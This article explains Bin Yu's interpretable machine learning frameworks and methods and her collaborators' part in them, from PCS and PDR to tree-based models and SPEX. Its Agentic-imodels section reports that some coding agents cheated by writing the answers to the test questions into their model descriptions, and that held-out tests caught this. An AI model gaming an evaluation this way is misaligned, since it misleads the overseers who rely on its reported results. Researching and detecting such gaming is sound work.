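# Bin Yu's influence on interpretable machine learning through her students and collaborators

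## The shared ideas and the people who developed them

Bin Yu is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, where she holds professorships in both the statistics department and the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. She is a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and a former president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. According to the Simons Foundation's *Bin Yu, Ph.D* page, she studies statistical machine learning and works on data problems in neuroscience, genomics and precision medicine.

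Machine-learning models find patterns in data and use them to predict new cases, often through calculations too complicated for anyone to follow. Interpretable machine learning is the attempt to extract information from these models that people can understand and use. Yu's group contributed two general frameworks. PCS (predictability, computability and stability) is a set of principles for trustworthy data analysis of any kind. PDR (predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance) is a set of standards for judging interpretations of a model. Both appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* within four months of each other, and Yu's co-authors wrote a large part of both.

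### Predictability, computability and stability

The main account of PCS is *Veridical data science* (2020), by Yu and Karl Kumbier, who was then in Berkeley's statistics department. It starts from a familiar problem. Getting from a scientific question to a published answer takes many human decisions, such as how to turn the question into something measurable, how to clean the data and which model to fit, but reports seldom show these decisions. Yu and Kumbier partly blame this omission for the number of false discoveries. They want analysts to apply three principles at every step and to keep a written record of their reasons. They call this veridical data science, "veridical" meaning truthful.

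Predictability serves as a reality check on a model. An analyst fits the model on one part of the data and scores its predictions on another part not used for fitting. If the predictions are poor, the model poorly describes the process that produced the data, and there is little reason to believe its other apparent findings. A random split of one dataset is the minimum. A biologist who wants to use the model on new cell lines should test it on some, and a social scientist with data from one city should try the model in another. Other reality checks also count, such as whether the model recovers established facts in the field.

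Computability, in the narrow sense Yu and Kumbier mostly use, means that an algorithm can finish running on realistic data with the available computers. Their example is the search for interactions, which are joint effects of two or more inputs that differ from the sum of their separate effects. The number of possible interactions among s out of p factors grows roughly as p to the power s. With 1,000 genes there are about 41 billion groups of four, too many to check one by one, so the analyst has to narrow the search and explain how. Computability also limits the other two principles, since testing stability may require running the same analysis hundreds of times.

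Stability is the central idea. A result is stable if it stays acceptably consistent under reasonable changes to the data or the model, which Yu and Kumbier call perturbations. To make this exact, the analyst chooses a target T(D, λ), a set of perturbations, and a measure of how much T varies across them. The target is the result of interest, which depends on the dataset D and the model or algorithm λ, and the perturbations are alternative datasets and models. A change counts as reasonable only if knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose can justify it.

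Classical statistics already deals with the instability that comes from sampling. A confidence interval describes how far an estimate might move with a different random sample from the same source. The bootstrap imitates those other samples by drawing new datasets, with replacement, from the original one. Neither covers the variation that comes from the analyst's choices.

In a hypothetical study, a laboratory measures several thousand genes in a group of patients to find the one most closely tied to a disease. The analyst removes measurements that look faulty by one rule, draws 100 bootstrap samples and ranks the genes in each. Gene A comes first in 95, so the finding looks robust to sampling error. A colleague repeats the analysis with a different, equally defensible cleaning rule, and gene A comes first in only 40. Drawing more bootstrap samples under the first rule would not have exposed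 the problem, because they would all have relied on the same cleaning decision. Pooling the two sets of results would give 135 first places out of 200, or 67.5 per cent, which describes neither analysis. Under PCS, the analyst reports both figures and, without a good reason to reject one of the rules, does not claim that gene A ranks first. A weaker claim may still hold, perhaps that gene A is in the top ten under both rules.

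Yu and Kumbier build on this idea in a procedure they call PCS inference. The analyst first specifies the question, the target and the perturbations, giving a reason for each. The analyst then drops any model whose prediction error exceeds a chosen threshold, so that a stable but wrong model isn't counted as evidence for a result. Finally, the analyst computes the target for each remaining model on each perturbed dataset and reports the spread, for instance from the 10th to the 90th percentile, as a perturbation interval. If the bootstrap is the only perturbation and there is only one method, this is an ordinary bootstrap confidence interval.

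Yu and Kumbier take a similar approach to hypothesis testing. The analyst creates data without the suspected effect, by simulation or by setting aside part of the real data as controls, and compares their perturbation interval with the one from the real data. Yu and Kumbier propose this partly to address the very small p-values common in genomics, some as low as 10⁻⁸. These p-values depend on the far tail of an assumed distribution, where there are hardly ever enough data to check the assumption.

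Yu and Kumbier tested the procedure on simulated data with 250 observations, where they knew which inputs mattered. Several of the six settings deliberately broke the assumptions of the usual linear model. PCS inference compared favourably with two established approaches in finding the true inputs without selecting false ones. The evidence is encouraging but modest, since they tested their own method and used a fairly simple kind of model. They call for much more vetting in practice, especially by other researchers.

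The analyst picks the perturbations, so a stability check can mislead. A short list of mild perturbations will make almost any result look stable, and one absurd perturbation can make a sound result look fragile. Yu and Kumbier concede that the choice is subjective, but reply that analysts also choose their probability models, often with little justification, and then take them very seriously. As a safeguard, they propose a notebook that combines code, charts and written reasons, from the framing of the question to the conclusions. This lets readers dispute particular decisions, provided they read it.

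Yu and Kumbier acknowledge that few of the ideas were new. Statisticians had used held-out data since the 1970s and the bootstrap since 1979. Yu had argued for stability at the modelling stage in a 2013 paper. In 2016, a group that included the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed "multiverse analysis", which repeats an analysis on data processed in several defensible ways. The 2020 paper extended stability to every stage of an analysis, including how the question is framed, and combined it with a prediction screen and a reporting format.

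### What makes an interpretation good

W. James Murdoch, Chandan Singh, Kumbier, Reza Abbasi-Asl and Yu wrote *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (2019) about interpreting models in particular, whereas PCS applies to data analysis in general. Researchers at the time called heatmaps, equations, sentences and lists of rules "interpretable", with no agreed way to compare them. Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that the data contain or that the model has learned. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem at hand.

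Errors can enter when a model is fitted to data and again when the model is interpreted, so each step has its own standard. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy, which other writers call faithfulness, is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. The third standard, relevance, depends on the audience. A patient, a doctor and a biologist may each want a different account of the same genomic model, and all of those accounts can be true.

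A model can do well on the first two standards and still be dangerous to act on. Murdoch and colleagues describe how the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his co-workers predicted deaths from pneumonia using 46 features of 14,199 patients. Their model added up one curve for each feature and one heatmap for each pair of features, so a reader could inspect every piece separately. One piece linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had treated patients with asthma so aggressively that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given those patients lower priority, but the researchers caught the error because they could read the model.

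Caruana's model was interpretable by design. Murdoch and colleagues include in this class models with few active inputs, models small enough for a person to work through mentally, and models whose parts make sense separately. Post hoc interpretation leaves a finished model unchanged and explains either general patterns across a dataset or a single prediction.

The choice between them often involves a trade-off between accurate description and accurate prediction. A simple model is easy to describe correctly but may predict badly on complicated material such as images. A large neural network may predict well while nobody can say accurately what it has learned. Post hoc methods cannot change the predictions, but they can describe the model wrongly. Murdoch and colleagues cite work in which popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar pictures for a trained network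 and for one with random settings, which had learned nothing. They recommend a model that is interpretable by design whenever it predicts reasonably well. The choice also depends on the purpose, since someone who audits a model for racial discrimination needs an accurate description above all, whereas an engineer may want an interpretation only as a means to better predictions.

Simple models are not always less accurate. In another case from Murdoch and colleagues, seven if–then rules, learned from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, predicted strokes about as well as competing methods. But the rules can change a good deal when the analyst retrains the model, so they are a fair description of that model but weak evidence about strokes. Murdoch and colleagues apply the stability principle in PDR by treating stability as a precondition for trusting an interpretation,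 and they advise against interpreting any part of a model that is unstable.

The lawsuit over race in Harvard's undergraduate admissions is a real counterpart to the gene example. An early analysis by the university's own research office found a significant negative association between being Asian and admission, with a coefficient of −0.418. When Harvard's expert later accounted for certain other variables, the association was no longer significant. The disagreement came from the choice of variables and had little to do with sampling error. Murdoch and colleagues fault both sides' analyses because such tests can at best establish an association, not its cause.

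PDR is weakest on measurement. Researchers can measure predictive accuracy on held-out data, but they have no agreed way to measure descriptive accuracy or relevance, and Murdoch and colleagues complain that they often rely on a few hand-picked explanations that look sensible. One partial remedy is to generate artificial data from a known rule, train a model until it predicts almost perfectly, and check whether the interpretation recovers the rule. This test is indirect, because a model could predict almost perfectly without learning the rule. For relevance, the strongest evidence Murdoch and colleagues recognise is that a method helps solve a real problem in some field.

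### Who wrote the papers, and where they went

According to notes attached to the two papers, all five authors designed the research for the 2019 paper and everyone except Yu carried it out. Murdoch and Singh, who contributed equally, wrote the text, so the wording of PDR is theirs. Yu and Kumbier shared every task on the 2020 paper, including the writing, and an earlier version formed a chapter of Kumbier's doctoral dissertation. Yu's students therefore helped develop the ideas as well as apply them, although Yu has the earlier claim to stability through her 2013 paper. Yu and Kumbier also thank Sumanta Basu for discussions over many years and Rebecca Barter for comments on drafts.

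Yu's formal relation to these people varied. Berkeley Lab describes Kumbier as her former doctoral student, and Microsoft names her as Singh's adviser. Agarwal, who began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2020, names her as adviser in a 2025 CV. Tan came to Berkeley with a doctorate in mathematics from Michigan and lists Yu as mentor in three successive posts. Her relation to Basu and Barter is less clear. *Welcome to Sumanta's Homepage* mentions Basu's postdoctoral position, shared between Berkeley's statistics department and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but names no mentor. The University of Utah's *Rebecca L. Barter, PhD* page lists a 2019 doctorate in statistics and a postdoctoral position, both at Berkeley, but names no adviser, although Barter and Yu were publishing together by 2018.

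Current jobs are harder to date. Barter's is the most firmly dated, since The Test Set's January podcast episode *Rebecca Barter* (2026) introduces her as a senior data scientist at Arene, a start-up that helps patients manage their medication. UCSF's page *Karl Kumbier, PhD* is undated but lists publications up to June 2025. Basu's homepage, also undated, gives Basu's rank as assistant professor at Cornell, but *Dr. Sumanta Basu* on ScholarLink, a less reliable directory, gives it as associate professor. No reliable source establishes where Murdoch went. The Org's *Jamie Murdoch*, a business directory entry, describes the founder of Breakpoint AI, who has a Berkeley doctorate in statistics and may be the same person.

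| Person | Role with Yu | Main joint work | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| W. James Murdoch | Co-author in Berkeley's statistics department | PDR | Not reliably known |
| Chandan Singh | Doctoral student | PDR; tree-based models | Microsoft Research (undated; latest entries 2024) |
| Karl Kumbier | Doctoral student | PCS; PDR; iterative random forests | Data scientist, University of California, San Francisco (undated; publications to 2025) |
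| Rebecca Barter | Co-author while a doctoral student and postdoc at Berkeley | Textbook on veridical data science | Senior data scientist, Arene; adjunct assistant professor, University of Utah (January 2026) |
| Sumanta Basu | Co-author; postdoc at Berkeley, 2014–2016 | Iterative random forests | Cornell University faculty (undated) |
| Yan Shuo Tan | Postdoc and visiting assistant professor, 2018–2022 | Tree-based models | Assistant professor, National University of Singapore (since 2022; CV from 2026) |
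| Abhineet Agarwal | Doctoral student | Tree-based models; SPEX, a method for explaining language models | Doctoral student at Berkeley (2025); no later post found |

These people also worked with one another, which makes it hard to credit any one method to a single pair of student and teacher. Barter, Kumbier, Singh and Tan all worked with Yu on a 2020 paper that forecast COVID-19 deaths in US counties. Tan mentored junior doctoral students in Yu's group from 2019 to 2022, and in the same period wrote papers on decision trees with Agarwal, who had just arrived. Some of these collaborations continued after the Berkeley years. Kumbier, Agarwal and Yu worked on a 2025 study of the genetics of enlarged hearts, and Singh and Tan published a paper together that year without Yu.

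## Finding stable patterns with decision trees and random forests

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether a patient is over 60. Each question splits the cases in two, and the tree ends in leaves, which are groups of cases with the same answers. The prediction for a new case is usually the average outcome in its leaf. A doctor can follow a small tree by hand. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of large trees and is usually more accurate, but it is too large for a person to follow. Yu's group has worked on extracting stable patterns from forests and on making small trees accurate enough to replace them.

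### Iterative random forests

Genes and proteins often act in combination, and biologists want to know which combinations matter. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf uses a particular set of inputs, so a forest that predicts well contains many candidate combinations. The important ones are hard to identify because the forest has thousands of paths, many of which also include irrelevant inputs.

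Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2018. Basu and Kumbier contributed equally, as did the two senior authors, James B. Brown and Yu.

The algorithm starts with an ordinary random forest, which at each split considers only a few inputs, chosen at random with equal probability. It scores each input by how much its splits helped to separate the outcomes. It then grows a new forest in which an input's chance of selection is proportional to its score, and repeats this process for several rounds. Useful inputs come to dominate the early splits. Inputs with low scores stay available because an input with little effect of its own may still matter in combination with others.

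The algorithm then searches the last forest for inputs that recur together. For each case and each tree, it lists the inputs on the path to the case's leaf. It draws several of these lists at random from one class of cases and keeps only the inputs that all of them share. Suppose three proteins appear together on 80 per cent of the paths. The probability that five random lists all contain the three proteins is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. For a trio that appears together on only 10 per cent of the paths, it is one in 100,000. A few hundred repetitions will almost certainly find the common trio, without checking every possible trio.

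Finally, the algorithm refits the weighted forest on 10 to 30 bootstrap samples and searches each refitted forest for interactions again. An interaction's stability score is the share of samples in which it appears, and Basu and colleagues focus on scores above 0.5. The score quantifies the stability principle of PCS, but it covers only resampling and not the analyst's other choices.

In simulations with known rules, the method often recovered combinations of up to eight inputs in settings where an ordinary forest rarely recovered combinations of more than two. Basu and colleagues then applied it to two biological problems.

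One task was to predict which of 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA were active enhancers, which help to switch on genes in the early embryo. The inputs included measurements of 23 transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and regulate genes. On held-out data, the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.5. Reweighting the inputs did not improve this figure, but it changed which patterns emerged. After five rounds of reweighting, nine three-way interactions had stability scores above 0.5, compared with none from the unweighted forest. One of them involved the proteins Krüppel, Giant and Zelda. Fewer than 10 per cent of the sequences were active where Krüppel binding was low, whatever the levels of the other two, but up to 60 per cent were active where all three were high.

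Basu and colleagues compared the 20 stable pairs of transcription factors with published research and found that 80 per cent were already known to interact physically. This is good evidence that the method can find real biological interactions. But it only tests the method against known results, in a system that biologists have studied closely for decades. The 80 per cent would be more informative if compared with the proportion of all 253 possible pairs that have a reported interaction. There was little published evidence for checking the three-way combinations, which are the method's main appeal.

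The other problem was human splicing, in which cells cut and join RNA so that one gene can produce several proteins. Basu and colleagues used 253 sets of measurements to predict whether cells included each of 23,823 gene segments at a high rate. Reweighting also improved prediction here, from 0.44 to 0.51 on the same scale. The method picked out H3K36me3, a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, which earlier research had linked to splicing. It also found a six-way interaction in half the bootstrap samples, and two five-way subsets of it in all of them. Searching the more than 100 billion possible six-way combinations took roughly as much computation as fitting a forest. Experiments are needed to determine whether the six elements work together.

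Two inputs with entirely separate effects can repeatedly appear on the same decision paths because both help predict the outcome, so appearing together is weaker evidence than the word "interaction" suggests. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish additive from non-additive effects. Its output is therefore best treated as a list of candidate interactions to test in the laboratory.

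### Testing the predictions in heart cells

*Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), published in *Nature Cardiovascular Research*, tested such a shortlist in a study of enlarged hearts. Epistasis means interaction between genes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) had described the work in a preprint with the same title. The senior authors were Yu and Euan Ashley, whose laboratory at Stanford ran the cell experiments.

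The data came from heart scans and genetic records of 29,661 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Common genetic variants have tiny effects on heart size, so Wang and colleagues adapted the algorithm to weak signals:

- They used two conventional genetic analyses, which test one variant at a time, to cut 15 million variants to 1,405.
- They compared only people with especially high or low heart mass and left out those in the middle. Because any cut-off would be arbitrary, they tried three.
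- They fitted a signed iterative random forest, an earlier variant that also records whether a high or a low value of each input appears on the path.
- They grouped neighbouring variants into regions of the genome, ranked the regions and their interactions, and kept those that were stable under all three cut-offs.

The forest classified people correctly only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That was the best average result among the methods compared, but it barely passes the prediction check that PCS requires before anyone interprets a model. The case for the findings therefore depends mostly on later evidence.

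The analysis produced six regions and three interactions, which paired a little-studied gene called CCDC141 with IGF1R, TTN and a region near TNKS. Sanchez and Yu (2026) report in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that cardiovascular biologists reviewed the candidates blind, alongside middle-ranked and random interactions as negative controls. This guards against experts finding a plausible story for whatever an algorithm produces, although Sanchez and Yu do not give the reviewers' scores.

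Ashley told Kay (2026), in *Behind the Science*, that to show causation, researchers have to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes". Wang and colleagues then grew heart muscle cells in the laboratory from stem cells, some from a patient with an inherited heart disease and some from an unaffected person. They used short pieces of RNA to silence three genes individually and two of the predicted pairs together, then photographed the cells as they flowed through a narrow channel.

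In healthy cells, silencing CCDC141 alone had no effect on size. Silencing IGF1R alone reduced the median size by 6.6 per cent, and silencing both reduced it by 9.3 per cent, more than the sum of the separate effects. In diseased cells, the reductions were 3.2 per cent for CCDC141, 5.3 per cent for IGF1R and 8.5 per cent for both. Wang and colleagues report that their statistical test rejected simple addition in both kinds of cell. The evidence is clearer in healthy cells, because the separate reductions in diseased cells add up to exactly 8.5 per cent. The test also supported an interaction between CCDC141 and TTN.

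Sanchez and Yu report that four of the five suggested genes and interactions were confirmed, but they do not say which one failed. Their scheme for grading interpretation methods places this result at the same level as the fruit-fly comparison, partly because both scored 80 per cent. But the heart study deserves more weight, because its predictions were then tested in experiments that could have refuted them, whereas the fruit-fly check relied on results that other biologists had already published.

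The heart study is the better kind of test, but it is very small. If the five trials were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 28 per cent to more than 99 per cent. They were not fully independent, since CCDC141 belonged to both silenced pairs. Similar experiments on low-ranked pairs would show how often any two heart genes interact. The researchers also could not repeat the genetic analysis in a second group of people, because no other large database combined heart scans with genetic records. All the participants were White British, so the findings may not hold for other populations.

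### Why a single tree struggles with sums

Forests are useful for finding candidates, but a doctor in an emergency department may need a model small enough to use by hand. A single tree can be that small. However, many relationships are roughly additive, meaning that each input contributes separately to the outcome, and single trees learn these inefficiently. If a house's price depends on its floor area plus its distance from a station, a tree that splits on floor area first has to learn the effect of distance again within each size group, from fewer houses each time.

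Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved a limit on how quickly a single tree can learn an additive relationship. If s inputs matter and each has a smooth effect, the tree's expected squared error cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), where n is the number of cases. With enough data, the best methods for additive relationships achieve a rate of n^(−2/3), whatever the number of inputs. With ten relevant inputs, the tree's limit is n^(−1/6), and halving the error at that rate takes about 64 times as much data. At the n^(−2/3) rate, it takes less than three times as much.

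The bound holds even if someone who knows the true relationship chooses the splits, so better splitting rules cannot remove it. It arises because each prediction averages the cases in one leaf and ignores the rest. The proof assumes "honest" trees, which use one set of data to choose the splits and another to calculate the averages. Standard software uses the same data for both, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the trees most people fit, although the explanation plausibly does.

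One response is to let each leaf borrow information from the larger groups above it. Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, do this after the tree is complete, without changing any of its splits. Let m₀ be the average outcome at the root, where all the cases start, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the averages at each step down to the leaf. Let N₀, N₁ and so on be the numbers of cases at those points. The new prediction is

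m₀ + (m₁ − m₀)/(1 + λ/N₀) + (m₂ − m₁)/(1 + λ/N₁) + …

where λ is a penalty that the analyst usually chooses by testing several values on held-out data. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary tree.

For example, suppose the averages from root to leaf are 10, 14 and 20, with 100 cases at the root and 10 at the middle node. An ordinary tree predicts 20. With a penalty of 10, the first step shrinks only slightly, from 4 to 4/1.1, or about 3.64, because 100 cases support it. The next step shrinks more, from 6 to 6/2, or 3, because only 10 cases support it. The prediction is 10 + 3.64 + 3, or about 16.6.

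Agarwal and colleagues show that this shrinkage is equivalent to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, with the tree's splits as inputs. They tested it on 16 datasets and found no case where it made predictions worse. For trees with 15 leaves, it improved the usual accuracy measures by an average of 6.2 per cent in classification and 9.8 per cent in regression. Gains were generally larger for small datasets and large trees. The method takes little computation and is easy to add, but it does not make the choice of splits more stable, so a new sample could still produce a different tree.

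FIGS (fast interpretable greedy-tree sums) goes further and changes the model from a single tree to a sum of trees. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an outcome that gains one point if X₁ is positive and another if X₂ and X₃ are both positive. One tree with a single split can express the first rule, another with two splits can express the second, and their outputs add up to the outcome. A single tree needs at least five splits, because it has to repeat the second rule under each branch of the first.

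FIGS builds its trees together, one split at a time. At each step, it calculates the errors that remain after adding up the current trees' predictions. It then considers every leaf of every tree, and the option of starting a new tree, and makes the split that reduces the errors most. It stops at a limit the analyst sets, so the model stays small. Tan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, each tree captures a separate additive part of the relationship. They also show that sums of trees can beat the lower bound on error for single trees, but that proof assumes the analyst already knows the best tree structures.

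On real data, FIGS predicted better on average than other rule-based methods when only a few splits were allowed. On two large datasets, about credit and reoffending, FIGS with fewer than 15 splits beat a forest of 100 trees. On a small diabetes dataset, it began to overfit as the number of splits grew. Tan and colleagues also built decision aids from three sets of children's emergency records. At the same rate of detecting real cases, FIGS was up to 20 per cent better than a standard tree at correctly ruling out children without the condition. The results are encouraging, but the comparison measures interpretability by the number of splits. A busy doctor may not find it equally easy to follow five splits in one tree and to add up the results of five splits in several trees.

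MDI+ corrects a bias in how forests rank their inputs. The usual score, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), adds up how much each input's splits reduce the error. A measurement with hundreds of distinct values offers more places to split than a yes-or-no question, so it has more chances to fit noise and appear important. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) links the problem especially to deep trees with small leaves, and reduces it by scoring inputs on cases left out of each tree's bootstrap sample. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), by Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, shows that a tree's MDI score is the fit of a partial linear regression on the tree's own training data, which inflates the score. MDI+ includes left-out cases, penalises large coefficients and adds the original input to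 the regression to capture smooth effects. In simulations, it often identified the true inputs more than 10 per cent better than its closest competitor. The correction also matters for iterative random forests, which use a version of MDI as their weights. *Local MDI+* (2025) extends the method to individual predictions, and *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) to data about networks.

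### From software for people to models for AI agents

Singh turned much of this work into software. The Python package imodels, which Singh, Keyan Nasseri, Tan, Tiffany Tang and Yu published in 2021, offers interpretable models and includes FIGS and hierarchical shrinkage. It uses the same commands as scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, so an analyst can replace a standard tree with one of the group's methods by changing a few lines of code.

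Singh and Tan have since extended this work without Yu. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) observe that AI agents now do much of the work of data analysis, using tools designed for human readers. In PDR terms, the audience that determines relevance has changed. The team had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrite a prediction model to make it more accurate and easier for a language model to understand.

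To measure understanding, the researchers gave a language model only the printed description of a fitted model and asked it questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. The coding agents worked with 43 of these tests and 65 datasets, and the researchers held out another 157 tests. Nine runs produced 467 models. One of them predicted almost as well as TabPFN, the most accurate existing method in the comparison, and passed 71 per cent of the held-out tests, against TabPFN's 17 per cent. FIGS did badly, despite its small trees, because its printed description grows with the data.

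Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new models to four AI agents working on BLADE, a set of 13 data-analysis problems with expert solutions. The agents' scores rose by 8 to 73 per cent. Directing the agents to the original imodels package instead made little difference, so the gain did not come merely from recommending a package. But the strongest agent gained least, so it is unclear how much the new models would help more capable agents. Another limitation is that a language model did the scoring.

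Some coding agents cheated by writing answers to the 43 tests into the model descriptions. Their models scored much worse on held-out tests, which exposed the cheating. When Singh and colleagues changed the language model that graded the tests, the scores stayed closely correlated, at 0.83 and 0.85. These checks follow the logic of PCS, with held-out tests as the reality check and the change of grader as the perturbation. They show that language models can use the descriptions, but Singh and colleagues have not tested whether people can.

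## Explaining neural networks and language models

A neural network makes predictions through layers of arithmetic with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Nobody can read these numbers the way a doctor reads a small decision tree, so Yu's students and collaborators have developed post hoc methods, which explain a network after it has been trained. Most of these methods detect interactions, because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine.

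Suppose a network that rates film reviews gives 0 to a blank text, +2 to "good", 0 to "not" and −2 to "not good". A common way to score a word is to delete it and see how the rating changes. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the rating from −2 to 0, so "good" looks like a negative word. Rating "good" by itself gives +2, but this doesn't show how the word affects the rating of "not good". No single score for "good" captures both facts. Such a score omits the interaction between the two words, which makes the phrase rate 4 points lower than the sum of their separate ratings.

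### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tackled this problem for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), then a standard design for language tasks. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each word. Contextual decomposition takes a chosen phrase and splits the state h at each step t into two parts:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

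Here β is the part due to the phrase alone, and γ is everything else, including joint effects of the phrase and other words.

The LSTM often multiplies two quantities, a + b and c + d, where a and c come from the phrase and b and d do not. The product is (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. The method assigns ac to β and the other three terms to γ. The network also passes sums through S-shaped curves, which cannot be expanded this way. For these, the method adds the components in every possible order and assigns each the average change it causes. After the last word, the contribution of β to the output is the phrase's score.

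The two parts always add up to the true state, but how the method divides credit between them at the nonlinear functions is a convention. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, therefore treats the scores as approximations.

In the phrase "used to be my favorite", four earlier methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues also compared the method's scores for single words with the weights in a simple linear model. The correlation was 0.76 on film reviews, compared with 0.72 for the best competitor, and 0.52 on Yelp reviews, compared with 0.56. These correlations are weak evidence of descriptive accuracy, because the weights show how a different model uses each word.

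*Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (Singh, 2022) describes two extensions. Singh, Murdoch and Yu made the explanations hierarchical by scoring small groups of words or pixels and repeatedly merging them into larger ones. With Laura Rieger, they used the scores during training so a specialist could penalise a network for relying on the wrong features.

### Finding circuits in transformers

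Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, have largely replaced LSTMs. Transformers contain attention heads, small units that move information between positions in a text. A circuit is a subset of a network's units that carries out a particular task. Researchers usually look for circuits by altering units and rerunning the network to see what changes, which can take hours.

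*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced CD-T, which adapts the earlier method to this search. CD-T splits each head's output into its average over many texts and its deviation from that average on the current text. It follows both parts forward using the network's own equations and measures how strongly the deviation affects the network's output. It keeps the most influential heads, looks for earlier heads that feed into them, and removes any that make the circuit perform worse. It stops when the circuit does about as well as the full network or no longer improves.

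Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks for which other researchers had already traced circuits by hand. The tasks were working out which person in a sentence receives something, comparing numbers, and completing the documentation for a piece of code. CD-T's average score for identifying the heads in these circuits was 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It took seconds, whereas an established automated method, ACDC, often took hours. Another method, EAP, was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

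The handmade circuits are an imperfect standard, so Hsu and colleagues also measured how much of the network's performance a circuit reproduces when the other heads are disabled. CD-T's circuits matched the full network's performance with fewer heads than EAP's. Its best circuits contained 0.4, 5.5 and 31.3 per cent of the network's units on the three tasks. But handmade circuits outperformed automated ones of the same size, and the experiments covered only attention heads, not the other main component of a transformer. A circuit also shows only where a computation happens, so people still have to work out what the computation means.

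### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so it can be used on commercial models whose internal workings are secret. Justin Singh Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues developed it at Berkeley with tools from information theory (*SPEX*, 2025). Yu's student Agarwal contributed equally with Kang and Butler.

The method hides, or masks, different parts of an input and treats the output as a function of the mask. For the "not good" example, let s be +1 when a word is visible and −1 when it is masked. The four ratings then fit this formula exactly:

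rating = −1 × s(not) + 0 × s(good) − 1 × s(not) × s(good)

The term for "good" is zero because revealing the word raises the rating by 2 when "not" is masked and lowers it by 2 when "not" is visible. The effect of "good" appears only in the last term, the interaction. Mathematicians call this sum of terms a Fourier expansion, and any function of a mask has one.

A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible terms, or more than 10³⁰. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of these involves only a few words. It finds them with an error-correcting code, a technique that engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals:

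- It chooses masks that combine the terms into a manageable number of sums, ideally with one large term in each.
- It shifts the masks in a fixed way and records which sums change sign. The pattern of changes acts as a coded message that identifies the words in the large term.
- It decodes the message, subtracts the term and repeats the process until it can find no more.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting. They compared SPEX with methods that score each part separately, including the popular LIME and SHAP, and with methods that check every interaction up to a certain size. They then used each explanation to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. In the table, 1 means perfect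 prediction and 0 means prediction no better than always guessing the average.

| Test set and input length | SPEX | Best method that scores parts separately | Best method that checks every interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | Not feasible |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
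| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Not feasible |

The main advantage of SPEX is scale. An exhaustive search does about as well on short inputs but is too slow to run on long ones. The test also gives a direct measure of descriptive accuracy, which PDR lacked. However, random masks hide about half of the text on average, so the scores mostly describe how the model handles incomplete passages.

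Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate errors. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, and added that pulling the lever might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". A small Llama model answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX linked its errors partly to the sentence about stretching, even though that sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever, which is the right answer. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent.

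The main drawback of SPEX is the number of calls it makes to the model, which was 31,488 in the main tests for an input with 93 to 215 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this to about a tenth by using another pattern in language models. A strong interaction among three words usually comes with strong effects for pairs and single words within that group. In two sets of 20 examples, more than 80 per cent of the closest smaller combinations were also among the strongest terms.

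Decision trees suit this pattern because they build combinations one split at a time. ProxySPEX runs the language model on a modest number of random masks and trains boosted trees to predict the outputs. Boosted trees are a series in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest; about 200 were enough in two of the tests. Butler and colleagues chose boosted trees over random forests partly because of the earlier work by Tan, Agarwal and Yu on why forests fit sums poorly.

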